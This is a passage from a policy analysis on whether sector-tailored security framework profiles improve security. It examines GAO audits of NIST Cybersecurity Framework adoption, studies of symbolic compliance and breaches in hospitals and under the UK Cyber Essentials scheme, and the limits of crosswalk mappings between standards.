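Another problem with the argument from variety is that when a framework is general enough for every firm, each firm has to make it specific by itself. A national bank has a department for that and may prefer the freedom. The nine-employee credit union has nobody to do this work, so it will most likely copy an example from the Reference Guide, or fill in the questionnaire and do nothing more.

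## What US auditors found about adoption of the cybersecurity framework

The second premise in the argument for tailoring is that organizations adopt profiles. The best official evidence on adoption comes from cybersecurity. A 2014 law requires GAO, the audit office of Congress, to review NIST's Cybersecurity Framework in a series of reports. For the 2018, 2020 and 2022 reports, GAO's auditors tried to establish how widely organizations used the framework. For the last two, they also tried to establish whether it had improved those organizations' security. They found that no federal agency had this information for most sectors.

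The auditors mainly questioned the sector risk management agencies, the nine federal agencies responsible for helping to protect the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. For example, Treasury covers financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers water. The Department of Homeland Security covers eight sectors alone and shares two more with other agencies.

GAO measured use of the general framework and of the guidance for applying it. It did not compare firms using a sector profile with firms using only the framework, so the audits cannot show what a profile adds. They are still relevant because most profiles are also voluntary and depend on the same companies choosing to adopt them.

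### Level and type of adoption

GAO distinguishes the level of adoption, which is the number or proportion of organizations in a sector that have adopted the framework, from the type, which is how they use it. Only the type gives any indication of whether safeguards changed. For example, two sectors could both have 60 percent adoption, with companies in one using the framework to choose and fund safeguards and companies in the other using its headings to organize board presentations.

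GAO's 2018 report cites a 2015 survey of 53 oil and gas companies. About two-thirds of the companies used the framework in some manner, but only half of those, or about one-third of all the companies surveyed, had integrated it into their cybersecurity programs.

The agencies also had no official definition of adoption. In a December 2013 memo, NIST had defined it broadly as any use of the framework as a key part of a systematic process for identifying, assessing, prioritizing or communicating risks. It left this definition out of the framework two months later. Some participants in the drafting had worried about making the document look like regulation, and NIST officials told GAO that a definition could hinder customization.

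To reassure companies worried about the cost, the same officials said that some organizations had reported adopting the framework in as little as six hours. Six hours is enough to read the framework and fill in a profile, but it is very little time to change how a company backs up its data or controls access to its systems.

### The 2018 audit: guidance without measurement

By February 2018, 12 of the 16 sectors had guidance on using the framework. Homeland Security had worked on the guidance for six of them, and other agencies and industry groups on the rest. GAO found that none of the nine agencies, and none of the industry councils that represent the sectors, had measured how many organizations in their sectors used the framework. Homeland Security did know how often people downloaded its guidance.

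Others had tried to measure adoption of the framework, with little success. A health care trade association found that 62 percent of 126 information security professionals worked at organizations that used it. A security company surveyed 338 professionals across several industries and found adoption "as high as 19 percent" in one sector. GAO warned that none of these surveys could represent a whole sector, because their samples were small or non-random or because the surveyors had not defined the population they were sampling. A group of university researchers drew a random sample of 100 publicly traded companies to test a questionnaire, but received only one reply. The researchers thought that companies saw risks in answering and did not want to invite regulation.

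Officials also described obstacles to adoption. Ten of the industry councils mentioned a lack of resources, eight competing regulations and industry requirements, seven other priorities, and five a lack of knowledge and skills. Officials from one sector said their existing requirements were often more specific to their industries than the framework was. This gives some support to tailoring, since it suggests that the framework's general wording discouraged some users. But it also means that a new profile may have to compete with sector-specific rules that companies already follow.

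### The 2020 audit: twelve known users

Two years later, two of the nine agencies had a method for determining adoption: the Department of Defense, for its contractors, and the General Services Administration, which shares responsibility for government facilities with Homeland Security. Two more had begun work on surveys, and the other five had nothing under way.

For the 2020 report, GAO also interviewed 12 organizations. The auditors chose six high-risk sectors, including energy, health care and financial services, and asked industry groups for lists of organizations that used the framework. They randomly picked one large and one smaller organization per sector from these lists. Since all 12 came from lists of users, the fact that they used the framework doesn't measure the level of adoption. The interviews are more useful for understanding the type of adoption.

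Six organizations reported full use, which GAO defined as using all the framework's elements, and six reported partial use. Two of the partial users counted themselves as users because they followed ISO 27001, an international security standard that overlaps with the framework. Any good controls they had came from that standard rather than the framework. It is hard to see what distinguished them from non-users, apart from their industry groups having named them as framework users.

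GAO then asked how much the 12 had improved through using the framework. Four said greatly, six said somewhat and two said a little. The example given for "great improvement" was extra funding or a reduction in risk that the organization would not have obtained without the framework. The example for "some improvement" was a benefit that it could have obtained anyway. On a strict reading, only four of 12 known users credited the framework with something they would otherwise have lacked. One of the six that answered "somewhat" said that without the framework it would have used a different one.

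One of the four enthusiastic organizations described a plausible way for the framework to change practice. It had used the framework to set out its current and target states, which helped it identify risks and apply common policies across the organization. The shared vocabulary also made cybersecurity easier to discuss when managers set budgets, and the cybersecurity budget went up. The extra money can pay for controls. But the organization credited the framework itself and its own comparison of the two states, and did not mention a sector profile.

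The 2020 report also contains the best description of the sector guidance, which by then covered 13 sectors. GAO summarizes each item in a sentence or two, and each time mentions mapping or aligning the framework with something else. For example, the guidance for dams maps the framework to six existing tools and standards, and the health care guidance maps it to the security rule under the federal health privacy law. The bank profile is on the list for the same reason. The documents may contain much else, but mappings were clearly a standard part of them.

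### The 2022 audit: three sectors of sixteen

GAO reported in February 2022 that, by the previous November, the agencies had determined adoption for three sectors, taken first steps toward doing so for four, and taken no steps for the other nine. The evidence for the first seven sectors varied a great deal.

| Sector | Status | What the agency had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | Determined | Share of contracts with a clause requiring a related NIST standard | About 95 percent |
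| Government facilities | Determined | Risk reports that federal agencies had to file | 71 of 96 agencies at risk or high risk, partly for not adopting elements of the framework |
| Water | Determined | Voluntary assessments of utilities | 146 of 264 eligible utilities had adopted the framework |
| Energy | First steps | Toolkit downloads and a poll sent to 145 experts at 77 companies | 71 percent of respondents reported implementing the framework |
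| Information technology | First steps | Survey of small and midsize businesses | 63 of 100 respondents used the framework |
| Transportation | First steps | Survey with 857 responses | Analysis unfinished |
| Food and agriculture | First steps | Request sent to about 350 representatives | Too few replies to use |

Even the three determined cases are weaker evidence of adoption than the label suggests. The defense figure counts contract clauses that require contractors to implement a different NIST publication, which the department had mapped to the framework. The department's inspector general had found in 2019 that officials did not consistently track whether contractors complied. So a contractor could count toward the 95 percent without having read the framework or implemented the other publication.

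The figure for government facilities is more informative because it rests on an assessment of the agencies. A presidential order in May 2017 required them to use the framework. Within a year they had produced reports and action plans in response, but about three-quarters were still at risk or high risk, which GAO attributes partly to incomplete adoption.

The energy poll allows a rough comparison between the general framework and a sector-specific tool, the Department of Energy's Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, which companies use to rate their security practices. In the poll, 59 percent of respondents reported implementing both the model and the framework, 23 percent only the model and 12 percent only the framework. In total, 82 percent had implemented the model and 71 percent the framework. This fits the idea that companies prefer guidance written for their sector, although the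 model is not a profile and came out almost two years before the framework. The poll reached only 77 companies, and GAO did not think it sufficient to determine adoption across the sector.

The nine sectors without any measurement included financial services and critical manufacturing. These were two of the sectors where a count would have been most useful, because banks had had a sector profile since October 2018 and NIST had written one for manufacturers. (The section on regulators covers what is known about banks' use of their profile.) The one number that kept rising was NIST's count of framework downloads, which passed half a million by February 2019 and reached about 1.6 million by October 2021. That count can include students, consultants and repeat downloads by the same company, so it doesn't show how many organizations use the framework.

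The agencies knew even less about improvements from using the framework. Agencies for only two of the 16 sectors, water and government facilities, had identified any, and agencies for three others had begun to look. Some of the government's examples of improvement are odd, such as the Director of National Intelligence publishing another framework, on cyber threats. In the energy sector, 12 of the 57 organizations that answered questions about their use of the framework reported improving their basic security practices.

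### A 32 percent rise at water utilities

The strongest result in the audits comes from an EPA cybersecurity program for utilities. On request, EPA assessed a utility using measures based on the framework and helped it draw up an action plan. By October 2021, 146 utilities had completed a first assessment and two follow-ups. They reported carrying out 38 percent of the activities on EPA's list at the first assessment and 50 percent after the second follow-up.

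GAO describes this as an increase of about 32 percent in protections against cyber risks. That figure is easy to misread because it is a relative increase (12 is about 32 percent of 38). On a list of 100 activities, the average utility would have gone from 38 to 50, with half the list still undone after three assessments.

This is the best evidence in the three reports because it concerns things utilities do. The activities GAO mentions include training staff and developing a list of best practices. The list is a document, so the score does include some paperwork, but a utility could not have raised its score much by filling in a crosswalk. If the answers were broadly honest, the utilities had more safeguards at the end than at the beginning, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view of frameworks, that they produce only documents.

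The cause of the rise is much harder to determine. The utilities had asked for the assessments, and managers who do that probably intend to improve security anyway. Advisers also went through the list with staff, left them with a plan and checked twice on their progress, and this help might have produced similar results with any sensible list. There were other pressures too, including the cybersecurity provisions of a 2018 federal law on water infrastructure.

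A comparison group would have helped to separate these causes. The 118 eligible utilities outside the group of 146 could have served as an imperfect one, but GAO gives no figures for them. Showing what tailoring adds would require comparing two groups of utilities that received the same help, one with the general framework and the other with a version written for water systems.

"Adoption" here may also mean little more than finishing the program, because the number of utilities that had adopted the framework, 146, is the same as the number that had completed all three assessments. GAO counted adoption in the sector as determined, although EPA had learned a fair amount about only a small, willing group of the tens of thousands of US water systems.

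### Why the agencies did not measure

Eight of the nine agencies told GAO that improvements were hard to identify because the framework was voluntary, so nobody had to report anything. Five said they could not isolate the framework's effect. Three said precise measures were hard to devise, three said there was no central place to share information, and three cited a weak cybersecurity culture or a lack of capacity in their sectors.

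Of the agencies, Treasury argued most persistently that it had no authority to compel financial institutions to answer questions about the framework. In 2020 it added that surveying all 800,000 organizations in the sector would be difficult. GAO acknowledged the lack of authority but kept its recommendation, arguing that the government needed to understand the framework's use to protect the sector.

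GAO was right to keep it. A random sample of a few thousand of the 800,000 organizations would be enough to estimate a proportion, if they replied. The main difficulty is getting replies, as the university researchers discovered, but Treasury officials had mentioned a way around it in 2018. They told GAO that bank regulators could ask about the framework during their examinations but were not doing so. EPA's experience also weakens the excuse. In 2018 it also said it had no legal authority to collect the information and no plan to measure adoption. Less than four years later it had the best data of any agency, because it had offered utilities something they wanted in return.

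The argument about cause and effect is harder to answer. Department of Energy officials pointed out that if a security tool chosen under the framework stopped an attack, the company would not know whether to credit the framework or the tool. Companies in the sector were also taking part in many cybersecurity initiatives at once. The department objected in 2020 that the recommendation implied agencies could trace improvements to a single initiative. GAO disagreed, but it mostly cited case studies and other resources on NIST's website. The department's argument was stronger, because case studies of satisfied users cannot show what would have happened without the framework. Its other objection, that collecting such information would make the framework less voluntary, is weaker, since a company can answer a survey and still ignore the framework.

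Communications industry officials told GAO in 2018 that measuring use of the framework too closely would waste resources, because a company's level of use is not a proxy for its security. They were right about the proxy, but without data on who uses the framework, nobody can compare users with non-users to test whether it works.

### The recommendations in 2026

According to GAO's records, the agencies have since done most of what the auditors recommended. By April 2026, GAO had closed as implemented eight of its nine 2018 recommendations, which were on measuring adoption. It had also closed eight of its ten 2020 recommendations, nine of which were for agencies to collect and report improvements. Treasury's recommendations from both years remain open, and GAO's page on the 2020 set listed the Department of Energy's as partially addressed in June 2026.

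GAO can close a recommendation even when the agency has not found an answer. The Department of Agriculture sent out several requests for information and revised its questions, but in January 2025 it concluded that adoption in food and agriculture was unknown because companies had little information and were unwilling to share it. GAO closed the recommendation on the grounds that the department now knew more about the limits of its data.

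Other agencies did report figures. The Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2023 that hospitals answering a survey had adopted 70.7 percent of the framework. This measures how much of the framework those hospitals covered, not how many hospitals use it. The Department of Defense found an average improvement of 42 percent in security practices among contractors that had completed its resilience analysis more than once. According to GAO, the department had mapped those practices to the framework. The result resembles the one from the water utilities and has the same weakness, since contractors that return for a second analysis are unlikely to be typical.

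Homeland Security had evidence beyond companies' own answers. Its cybersecurity agency scans the networks of organizations that enroll in a free service, and between April 2022 and June 2023 the average number of vulnerabilities on their networks that attackers were known to have used fell. The scans come closer to measuring actual security than a questionnaire can. But these organizations had volunteered, and the scans themselves could have prompted the repairs. Homeland Security linked the improvement to a short set of performance goals it had written for all sectors, each matching a practice in the framework. The improvement may therefore owe as much to a general list with clear priorities as to anything tailored to a sector.

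Later audits show that the gaps persist. In a 2024 report on ransomware in manufacturing, energy, health care and transportation, GAO again recommended that agencies determine their sectors' adoption of cybersecurity practices. In November 2026, GAO reported that the two agencies responsible for food and agriculture had met most of 16 legal requirements for supporting the sector but had not fully met five, which covered information sharing and emergency preparedness. Both agencies blamed a shortage of staff and resources.

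Treasury told GAO in January 2023 that it planned to work with the financial industry on ways to determine adoption. In April 2025, it referred GAO to a sector plan under which working groups would measure progress. As of April 2026, GAO was still waiting for Treasury to identify any steps it had taken. Treasury had announced the financial sector's AI framework in February 2026. Unless it finds a way to collect adoption data, it will be no better able to tell how many banks use the AI framework than how many use the cybersecurity framework.

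## Whether adopting a security standard changes controls and breaches

GAO's auditors could not establish how many organizations used the Cybersecurity Framework, so they could hardly learn whether it worked. Researchers have learned more about other security standards, especially in American hospitals and in a British certification scheme. Their work bears on two premises of the argument for tailoring, that adopting a standard changes the controls an organization operates and that those changes reduce harm.

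These studies measure different outcomes, which people often merge. Some measure paperwork, such as a certificate, a policy or a passing score. Others measure controls in operation, and a few measure breaches or losses. Good results on one do not guarantee good results on the next. For example, auditors certified in September 2013 that the retailer Target met the payment-card industry's security standard, and Target suffered a massive data breach that November (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020, *Compliance Cautions*).

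### Why outside pressure produces symbolic adoption

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) compares symbolic adoption to a burglar alarm sticker. Burglars tend to avoid a house with a sticker in the window, whether or not the house has an alarm. A security certificate can work the same way, because customers and regulators can see the certificate but not the servers.

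The explanation comes from institutional theory, a branch of sociology that studies how organizations respond to the expectations around them. An organization may adopt a practice because it works, or because people whose approval it needs expect it to. Full implementation costs money and disrupts daily work, so an organization that mainly wants approval can adopt the visible part and leave its operations unchanged.

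More pressure to get certified may not improve a firm's controls, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a certificate brings a firm $100,000 of business and the paperwork costs $10,000. Working controls would cost another $80,000 and prevent $50,000 of losses. The firm makes $90,000 by doing the paperwork alone and $60,000 by also installing the controls, so it does only the paperwork. If customer demand doubles the certificate's value, both figures rise by $100,000 and the firm's choice stays the same. But suppose an inspector has a 40 percent chance of catching a firm without controls and canceling its certificate. At the certificate's original value, doing the paperwork alone now makes the firm $50,000 on average, so it does better by installing the controls.

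Angst and colleagues cite an earlier study that fits this account, which found that American hospitals facing active inspection by an accreditation body were more likely to put quality management programs into real use. Timing may matter too. Emily Block, a co-author, said in the University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018) that early adopters of a practice tend to have technical reasons, while later ones are more often seeking legitimacy. If that holds for frameworks, the organizations that raise an adoption rate from 50 to 80 percent will have changed less than the first adopters did.

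### Breaches at American hospitals

Angst and colleagues followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and identified 938 data breaches, mostly from a public list. They counted how many of ten security technologies, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers, each hospital had in service. This count reflects controls more than paperwork, though a hospital can have an encryption system and still leave half its laptops unencrypted.

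Hospitals with more of these technologies had more breaches. Angst and colleagues checked whether breaches were prompting hospitals to buy more security, and the result hardly changed. They then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over time. In one group, which they called substantive adopters, the likelihood was roughly flat after 2006. In the other, which they called symbolic adopters, it rose steeply, and faster at hospitals with more security technology. As their theory predicted, symbolic adopters were more likely to be small, old, for-profit and part of a small health system. They had wrongly expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters too.

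The main weakness is that nobody observed symbolic adoption. The model sorted hospitals by their breach records, so the finding that symbolic adopters have more breaches is partly true by construction. The hospitals' characteristics give the labels some independent support, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that small hospitals with little money have poor security.

Unless the model fits badly, the symbolic group must also be small, at most one hospital in 18. By 2013, the estimated probability of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher in that group than in the other, yet only about 2 percent of all the hospitals had a recorded breach that year. People who cite the study as evidence that security adoption is mostly for show are reading too much into it.

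*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) measured breaches and perceived compliance separately, using data from 243 hospitals. Among hospitals with mature security operations, a breach lowered compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. Perceived compliance is closer to paperwork than to controls, so the result may not count against the premise that changed controls reduce harm. It may only mean that a hospital's opinion of its own compliance is a poor guide to what its staff do.

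The same two researchers later used a stronger design in *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018). The US government had begun paying hospitals that attested to "meaningful use" of electronic health records, a standard that included protecting patient data. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that had attested with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how their breaches changed. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement in the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. Attestation had no detectable link with malicious breaches by insiders.

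This is the best evidence here that adopting a requirement written for one sector can reduce breaches. The early rise in accidents is also believable, since staff were learning new systems. But attestation came with new software and federal money, and any of these could have produced the gains. Matching also accounts only for differences recorded in the data, so two hospitals matched on size and type could still have very different IT directors.

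Newer research complicates the finding that security technology does not help. Hospitals that joined a health information exchange, a network for sharing patient records, cut their risk of a breach by 35 percent, according to a summary from Temple University (2025). The researchers attribute the fall to the security tools that hospitals added after joining, and the effect was stronger where the exchange was well governed. Perhaps hospitals that share records have reason to care whether their partners' safeguards work, and not only whether they exist. The study supports a link between controls and breaches, but it did not test whether adopting a security standard changes controls.

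### Problems that remain under full compliance

Symbolic adoption means failing to do what a standard requires. Stevens and colleagues instead assumed that organizations comply perfectly and asked what could still go wrong. Experienced security researchers read three American standards line by line, and four compliance experts then judged a sample of the problems the researchers had found.

| Standard | Who must follow it | Controls | Problems found | Confirmed by experts |
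|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | Government agencies that hold federal tax data | 309 | 81 | 17 of 20 |
| PCI DSS | Any organization that handles card payments | 851 | 46 | 18 of 20 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | Operators of the power grid | 79 | 21 | 1 of 9, with 7 more judged plausible |

Many of the problems are gaps that also appear in the profiles described earlier. The tax standard requires a review of access policies every three years or after a "significant change", but it does not define a significant change or say who should do the review. Stevens and colleagues point out that a recruiter with no security training would qualify. They partly blame the passive voice, and recommend that every requirement name a responsible person. None of the 21 problem passages in the power-grid standard does so. When the grid regulator fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 violations, it identified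 confusion over who was responsible for which tasks as a key cause.

Other requirements make security worse. The tax standard requires agencies to make passwords expire, which encourages workers to write the new ones down near their desks. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of 135 American and Canadian colleges with NIST's current guidance and found the same outdated practice. An auditor can confirm that a college or tax agency enforces password expiry, even though this control may make the institution less secure.

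Stevens and colleagues also found rules that discourage extra safeguards. Under the payment-card standard, assessors make some additional checks only if the company has automated monitoring or wireless scanning, so a company without them cannot fail those checks. Power-grid operators can be fined up to $1 million a day, even for violations they report themselves. Someone who helped write the grid standard said that this encourages operators to do the minimum, because looking for further weaknesses may turn up something they have to pay for.

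Yet weak penalties have drawbacks too. Only 32.4 percent of organizations fully complied with the payment-card standard in 2022. In *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, Park and Hastings (2025) see poor enforcement as a likely reason, noting that the standard's sanctions are orders of magnitude smaller than those under two European laws on data protection and network security. Bigger fines would probably raise compliance, but whether they would also improve security depends on what inspectors look at, and when. Inspectors who arrive on schedule see companies at their best. A payment-card assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies often put off repairs, then assign one or two people to them for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

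The study measures the quality of the standards' text and contains no data on breaches. It assumes perfect compliance with the literal wording, which is more realistic than it sounds because all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists. But the study used only four experts, and the researchers read each document in isolation. The power-grid expert, who confirmed only one of the nine problems he reviewed, said that other standards in the same family make up for some of the gaps.

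### The British certification scheme

Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, covers five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and security updates. An organization can get certified by completing a self-assessment questionnaire that an assessor reviews, or pay for a higher level at which an assessor also tests its systems. The scheme is the same for every sector but is much more specific about safeguards than the NIST framework.

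For the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a consultancy commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 606 organizations that held or had once held the certificate and 516 that had never held it. The survey recorded what respondents said about their controls and their confidence, but did not count successful attacks.

Most certified organizations were positive about the scheme, and 82 percent were confident that its controls protected them against common threats. Some gave examples of changed practice, including a large business that said the scheme had led it to notice 500 or 600 machines near the end of their working lives that nobody would otherwise have been watching. The argument for tailoring depends on changes of this kind, but this one came from a general scheme.

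The same respondents also rated how far they would have put each of the five controls in place without certification, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Taken literally, these ratings mean the scheme changed very little. DSIT suggests that respondents overestimated their own diligence, and it is probably right, because 88 percent also said the scheme had improved their understanding of how to reduce their risks. But if respondents are that unreliable about what they would have done, their praise for the scheme is also less credible. Organizations that had never been certified reported similarly high understanding and confidence.

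Thirty-five percent of users said their main reason for getting certified was that government contracts required it, the most common answer. A contract requirement combined with a self-completed questionnaire is close to the situation in which Angst and colleagues would expect symbolic adoption. The survey cannot show how much symbolic adoption occurred, because nobody inspected the respondents' systems.

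The survey's samples were also weak. It relied on certification companies to pass the questionnaire to their customers, and some may not have done so. Only 6 percent of the uncertified organizations that the consultancy telephoned took part. The survey matched certified and uncertified organizations only on broad features such as size, so differences between them could have existed before certification.

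The scheme's most striking reported result is that organizations with the certificate made 80 percent fewer insurance claims than others with the same policy, a figure DSIT cites from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency. Claims reflect real losses, so they measure outcomes better than confidence does. But the comparison does not separate the certificate's effect from differences between the firms that chose to get it and those that did not. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* gives a similar figure, but it is weaker evidence because it comes from a single wealth management company, which reported about 80 percent fewer incidents after requiring certification throughout its network of partners.

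About 31,000 of the country's more than five million organizations held a certificate under the scheme in early 2024. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the think tank RUSI, called some of the results promising but said in RUSI's *Trickle-down cyber economics* (2024) that such low take-up made the scheme's value for money hard to judge.

### Whether the right controls stop attacks

The British government also says that the five controls stop up to 99 percent of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. This figure comes from a 2015 analysis of 200 known software flaws. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that the analysis found complete protection against only 131 of them. In a later version of the research, which DSIT also cites, the controls fully dealt with 69 percent and partly dealt with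 29 percent of the 137 flaws that applied to at least one of the companies considered. A total close to 99 percent therefore depends on counting partial protection.

Even the lower figures describe what would happen under good conditions. Woods and Seymour (2024) point out in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* that the analysis assumed companies install security updates promptly, which many don't. The analysis also sampled flaws at random, whereas attackers choose the most useful ones, and only about 5 percent of known flaws are ever exploited.

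Badva and colleagues used a more realistic method. They reconstructed 45 incidents from a security company's files, tracing each step of the attack and marking where a control could have blocked it. The five controls could have stopped most of the attacks at the first stage. Once an attacker got further inside, an organization would often have needed backups, monitoring or other safeguards outside the scheme. These findings are the researchers' judgments about what would have happened. They also studied only successful attacks, so they could not measure how often the controls work or fail in ordinary use.

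Woods and Seymour instead reviewed 18 studies of real organizations facing real attackers. Reducing the number of systems exposed to the internet had the strongest association with fewer incidents, followed by installing security updates quickly. The results for multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, were much less consistent. In a study of Microsoft accounts, it cut the risk of a takeover by 99 percent. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organizations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer claims. One explanation is that an organization can say it uses multi-factor authentication while leaving some accounts without it.

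Woods and Seymour conclude that results depend more on how an organization implements a control than on whether it has one, and that rules requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. Marsh found fewer claims among organizations that fixed serious flaws within seven days, and a rule can require that. The evidence does count against requirements that an organization can meet by answering yes to a question about updates. Many of the outcomes and control objectives in the NIST and financial frameworks specify no frequency, so an organization could meet them this way.

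### Why adopters are hard to compare with everyone else

Nearly all this research compares organizations that chose to adopt a security measure with others that did not, and well-run organizations are more likely to adopt. Woods and Seymour report that, among ransomware victims, 69 percent of organizations with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 percent of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not help a company recover its files, so the likely explanation is that companies with it also had better backups and better staff. The same kind of difference could account for part of the gap in British insurance claims and some of the improvement at the water utilities that asked EPA for help.

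Detection creates an error in the other direction. An organization with good monitoring notices attacks that others miss, so it can look less secure in a survey. In one poll that DSIT cites, 50 percent of Cyber Essentials users reported being targeted in the past year, compared with 24 percent of organizations that had never been certified. It seems unlikely that the certificate attracted enough attackers to explain that gap. Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about hospitals' new security systems may draw hackers, but they also cite an estimate that only one breach in ten is ever discovered. If better equipment raises that share, hospitals with more security technology could report more breaches even if they suffer fewer.

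Because these errors have opposite effects, a simple comparison of adopters and other companies could make a standard look better or worse than it is. Using insurance claims reduces the detection problem, because a company usually notices a loss large enough to claim for, but it doesn't remove the difference in quality between the two groups.

Much of the evidence comes from companies that hold the data and may have an interest in the results. Eleven of the 18 studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed came from industry, including insurers and companies that sell security ratings. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer that produced one of the reports. These interests don't make the findings wrong, and insurers have a reason to be accurate because they lose money if they misjudge which controls prevent claims. But several of the industry reports did not state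 their sample sizes clearly, and outsiders usually cannot repeat the analysis.

### A trial that would isolate tailoring

In a convincing test of sector profiles, researchers would recruit similar organizations, such as several hundred mid-sized manufacturers, that had used neither the general framework nor the sector profile. They would randomly assign each organization to receive one of the two documents, with the same amount of help. A year or two later, inspectors who did not know which document a plant had received would visit at short notice, ask it to restore a backup, and check whether former workers could still log in.

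Random assignment would deal with the problem that better-run firms are more likely to adopt a standard, and the inspections would replace the firms' own accounts. Inspections matter because outside scans reach only systems exposed to the internet, and questionnaires, though they cover everything, depend on the honesty and knowledge of whoever fills them in.

Such a trial should use controls as its main outcome because breaches are too rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)² members, where p and q are the rates in the two groups. If a profile cut the annual breach rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, the trial would need about 2,300 organizations in each group. If it raised the share of plants that can restore a backup from 40 to 55 percent, the trial would need only about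 170 plants in each group.

A third group in the trial would help separate the effect of tailoring a framework to a sector from the effect of adding detail. If banks did better with the financial sector's AI framework than with NIST's, for example, the reason could be only that the sector's framework is more detailed. The third group would receive a general document as detailed as the profile but with no sector-specific material. Any difference between this group and the profile group would then be due to the tailoring.

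No published study appears to have made even the two-group comparison. Kwon and Johnson compared hospitals that attested to a health-care standard with hospitals that did not, and the British evaluation compared certified organizations with uncertified ones. The 2025 paper *A systematic review of voluntary cybersecurity standards and frameworks* ranks standards by how much academics have studied them, so its ranking does not help an organization choose the one that works best.

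Indirect comparisons between sector-specific and general standards are hard to interpret. In the data from Stevens and colleagues, the power-grid standard has about 27 problems per 100 controls, and the payment-card standard, which applies across industries, has about 5. Yet the researchers judged the power-grid standard the strongest of the three standards they examined. The problem rates mostly reflect how each document divides its requirements, so we can't use them to determine which type of standard is better.

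In the British evaluation, 42 percent of the 53 organizations certified under ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls. An organization can evidently be certified under a broad standard and still lack safeguards that a short, specific list would include. This suggests that specific requirements are valuable, but because both standards are written for every sector, it gives no reason to think that those requirements have to come from a sector profile.

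Because profiles appear in different sectors at different times, researchers could run a cheaper study by surveying the same firms every year and comparing changes in a sector that gets a profile with changes in a similar sector still waiting for one. DSIT already runs a survey of this kind, which reached its fifth year in 2025 with 521 businesses and 273 charities. Those few businesses are spread over the whole economy, so the survey would need many more from the two sectors being compared, and some inspections to check their answers.

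## What crosswalk documents can and cannot establish

A company that follows one security standard and has to meet a second usually uses a crosswalk to find out how much of the work it has already done. Publishers of control catalogues now offer crosswalks for NIST's AI framework. A well-made crosswalk shows how two texts overlap, but people often use one to claim that an organization that satisfies the first text has also satisfied the second. That claim can be wrong even when every row of the table is correct.

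### Who makes crosswalks, and how

Compliance staff use crosswalks to find which of their existing records are relevant to a new standard. Auditors use them to decide which results from one assessment count toward another. Software vendors build them into products that track compliance, and standards bodies use them to compare a new edition with the old one.

NIST runs a public catalogue of crosswalks. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes how analysts worked without it. An analyst might copy two documents into a spreadsheet, use the section headings to guess where related material was, and read through those passages. Other people did the same job elsewhere and reached different answers.

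*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) contains NIST's instructions for mappers, which are meant to make the results more consistent. Mappers should first write down who will use the table and why, which kinds of item it pairs, and how exhaustive it will be. They then choose a way of describing relationships, try it on a sample, and ask other experts to review the sample. They should also record a reason for every pairing.

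Many crosswalks skip most of this and record only that two items are related, as the last column of the Manufacturing Profile does. Scarfone and colleagues think such tables save people "a little time" by pointing them to relevant passages, but readers still have to study both documents to learn how the items are related.

A place in NIST's catalogue doesn't mean NIST agrees with the pairings. NIST checks that a submission follows its format and opens it to public comment, but does not validate the content if the submission involves a document NIST doesn't own. It warns users that the mappings come with "no guarantees or endorsements".

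### Five relations between two texts

One of NIST's methods borrows from set theory. It treats each outcome or control as the set of things its text asks for, and a mapper chooses one of five relations for each pair. In the examples below, A is an outcome, B is a control, and each letter in braces stands for one of those things.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A is equal to B | Both have the same content | A = {a, b}, B = {a, b} |
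| A is a subset of B | B has everything in A and more | A = {a, b}, B = {a, b, c} |
| A is a superset of B | A has everything in B and more | A = {a, b, c}, B = {a, b} |
| A intersects with B | They overlap, but each has something the other lacks | A = {a, b}, B = {b, c} |
| No relationship | They have nothing in common | A = {a}, B = {b} |

If the outcome is equal to the control or a subset of it, an organization that carries out the whole control has met the outcome. With the other three relations, carrying out the control leaves some or all of the outcome unmet. "Intersects with" is especially vague because it applies whether two texts share 99 of their 100 parts or only one.

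The mapper also has to choose whether to compare the two texts' wording, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of an outcome on managing identities that appears in both NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework. The versions are almost identical, but one says "users" and the other says "individuals". They only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal when compared by meaning, provided the two words mean the same thing in their respective documents.

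Another NIST method may suit an organization that is planning work. It records whether doing one thing helps achieve another, and whether the first is an example of the second, an essential part of it, or a prerequisite. A hospital could learn from such a mapping that it needs an inventory of its AI systems before it can monitor them, so it would at least know where to start. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set relations mainly for very similar documents, where few pairs merely intersect.

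### A mapping of the AI framework

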